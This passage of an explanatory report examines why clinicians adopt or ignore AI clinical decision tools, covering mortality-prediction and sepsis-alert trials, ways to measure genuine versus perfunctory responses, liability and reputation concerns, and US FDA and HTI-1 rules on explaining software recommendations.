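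Those physicians' doubts are understandable. By the end of the study, 35% of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4% of the others. The model did distinguish between the two groups, but most of the people it flagged were still alive. Explanations might have persuaded some of the doubters, but the low threshold would still have flagged many patients who were not about to die. Oncologists also sometimes use predictions that come without explanations. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 oncologists estimated the survival of hypothetical lung cancer patients more accurately after they saw an unexplained estimate.

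To find out how much the model itself contributed, the hospital could have sent some clinicians the same texts about patients chosen by a simple rule, such as everyone whose cancer had spread. It could also have added reasons to half the texts.

### Did care change, or only the records?

Both trials counted a conversation when a clinician filled in a particular template in the health record. A clinician who knew her numbers would appear in Thursday's email could have started recording the kind of conversations she had always had, or filled in the template after a very brief one.

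Among patients who died, the share who received chemotherapy or a similar drug in their last 14 days fell from 10.4% before the intervention to 7.5% after it. Manz and colleagues treat this drop as evidence that the conversations changed care. If clinicians had only been filling in templates, there would be no reason for treatment to change.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The raw figures show a 30% reduction in the odds, which could easily be due to chance in a group this size. The reduction became 75%, and statistically significant, only after adjustment for clinic and time period. Deaths in hospital, intensive care admissions, hospice enrolment and time in hospice did not change significantly. In the later trial, adding both the peer comparisons and the questionnaires increased the number of recorded conversations but did not significantly change palliative care referrals or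 aggressive treatment near death.

### Compulsory responses

A hospital can require clinicians to respond instead of only encouraging them. Duke's nurses had to phone a doctor about every flagged patient, and Yale tracks whether nurses complete the eCART checklists, which have a 90% completion rate. Older decision-support systems did better when clinicians had to give a reason for overriding the advice. However, no trial seems to have compared compulsory and optional responses to the same AI alert.

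If an alert won't close until a nurse chooses an answer, uptake will be close to 100%, because even nurses who have given up on the tool have to click something. The hospital then can't use uptake to tell whether clinicians have abandoned the tool.

The answers themselves are more informative. Suppose two wards each get 1,000 alerts, 200 of them correct, and nurses have to confirm or dismiss every one.

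| | Correct alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Total confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 800 (20%) | 280 |
| Ward B | 56 of 200 (28%) | 224 of 800 (28%) | 280 |

Nurses on wards A and B respond to every alert and confirm the same number of them. But nurses on ward A are three times as likely to confirm a correct alert as a false one, while the answers on ward B are unrelated to whether the patient has sepsis. The nurses on ward B may be clicking without thinking, or they may be trying hard and failing to tell which patients have sepsis.

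We can roughly apply this test to TREWS, whose users could leave an alert unanswered. We can infer from the accuracy and confirmation rates at Johns Hopkins that clinicians confirmed around 76% of the correct alerts and 25% of the false ones. Many of them must therefore have been thinking about their answers. The true gap between these two rates could be wider or narrower, because the treatment and tests that follow a confirmation can affect whether a patient meets the researchers' criteria for sepsis.

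The hospital can also check its logs for nurses who answer within two seconds without opening the chart, since they probably haven't assessed the patient. If most nurses choose the top answer, the hospital can shuffle the order and see whether most still choose whichever is at the top. It can also check whether tests or treatment follow when a nurse confirms sepsis. A more direct test would be to make answers optional on randomly chosen wards. If far fewer nurses answered there but patients got antibiotics just as quickly, the compulsory answers were probably achieving little.

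### Fear of blame

Legal liability could encourage or discourage use. A doctor might follow a tool because a record that she dismissed its alert could count against her in court, or ignore it because she would be responsible if its advice harmed someone. The breast radiologists who refused to cancel a biopsy over a missing mark may have been worried about blame, but they also had good medical reasons to be careful. There seems to be no good evidence on whether changing liability rules would change how much clinicians use AI tools.

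Doctors may also worry about their reputations. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AI Persuasion, Bayesian Attribution, and Career Concerns of Doctors*, use an economic model to argue that an unexplained result can be more persuasive than an explained one. Suppose a radiologist sees no sign of cancer but the AI reports some, and she accepts its result if she puts the chance of cancer above 50%. If she knew the AI had spotted something she missed, she would put the chance at 80%. If she knew it was relying on a mark she had judged harmless, she would put it at 30%. When the AI shows its reasons, she will therefore accept its result only in the first case. When it doesn't, and she thinks the two cases equally likely, she will put the chance at 55% and accept the result every time.

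The conclusion depends on the numbers. If only a quarter of disagreements came from something she had missed, she would put the chance at 42.5% and reject every unexplained result. Explanations would then make the AI more persuasive.

A doctor who accepts the AI's judgement over her own could damage her reputation by looking less skilled. In the model, skilled doctors ignore an explained result when they trust their own judgement more, and less skilled doctors copy them to protect their reputations, even when the AI is probably right. If the result is unexplained, skilled doctors follow it, so less skilled doctors can do the same without hurting their reputations. This is a theory, not a finding about real doctors. Its main version also assumes that the AI never reports an abnormality that isn't there, so the theory is a poor fit for tools with many false alarms.

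### Rules on showing the basis for advice

US rules give software companies an incentive to explain their tools. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from the FDA's device rules. One condition is that clinicians can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software. A company can still sell a tool that fails this condition, but the tool counts as a device.

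The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) reports that the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation when only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term the FDA doesn't define. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that such software must still meet the other conditions, including the one about reviewing the basis for its recommendations.

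According to the National Law Review, the FDA expects companies to provide a plain-language account of the software's methods, data, testing and limitations, along with enough information about the patient for a clinician to review the recommendation. The Review also says the software should suggest options instead of issuing definitive diagnoses, especially in urgent settings. Sepsis alerts don't fit these conditions well, because a nurse may have to act before she has time to review the recommendation.

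A separate federal rule, HTI-1, covers health record systems, and *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) lists it among the main US rules for AI in health care. It requires companies with certified record systems to give customers information about how their predictive tools were developed and tested. Federal officials have proposed withdrawing those requirements.

There seems to be no evidence that either set of rules has changed how much clinicians use AI tools. HTI-1 mainly addresses secrecy about how a tool is designed, which matters more to a hospital choosing a tool than to a nurse answering an alert. The FDA's condition is closer to what clinicians ask for because it covers the recommendation in front of them, but a company could meet it with an explanation that clinicians don't read.

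An effect may be easiest to measure when a company changes its display to meet the rules, or removes something from it because the rules no longer apply. If the model and the timing of its alerts stayed the same, hospitals could compare clinicians' responses before and after the change.
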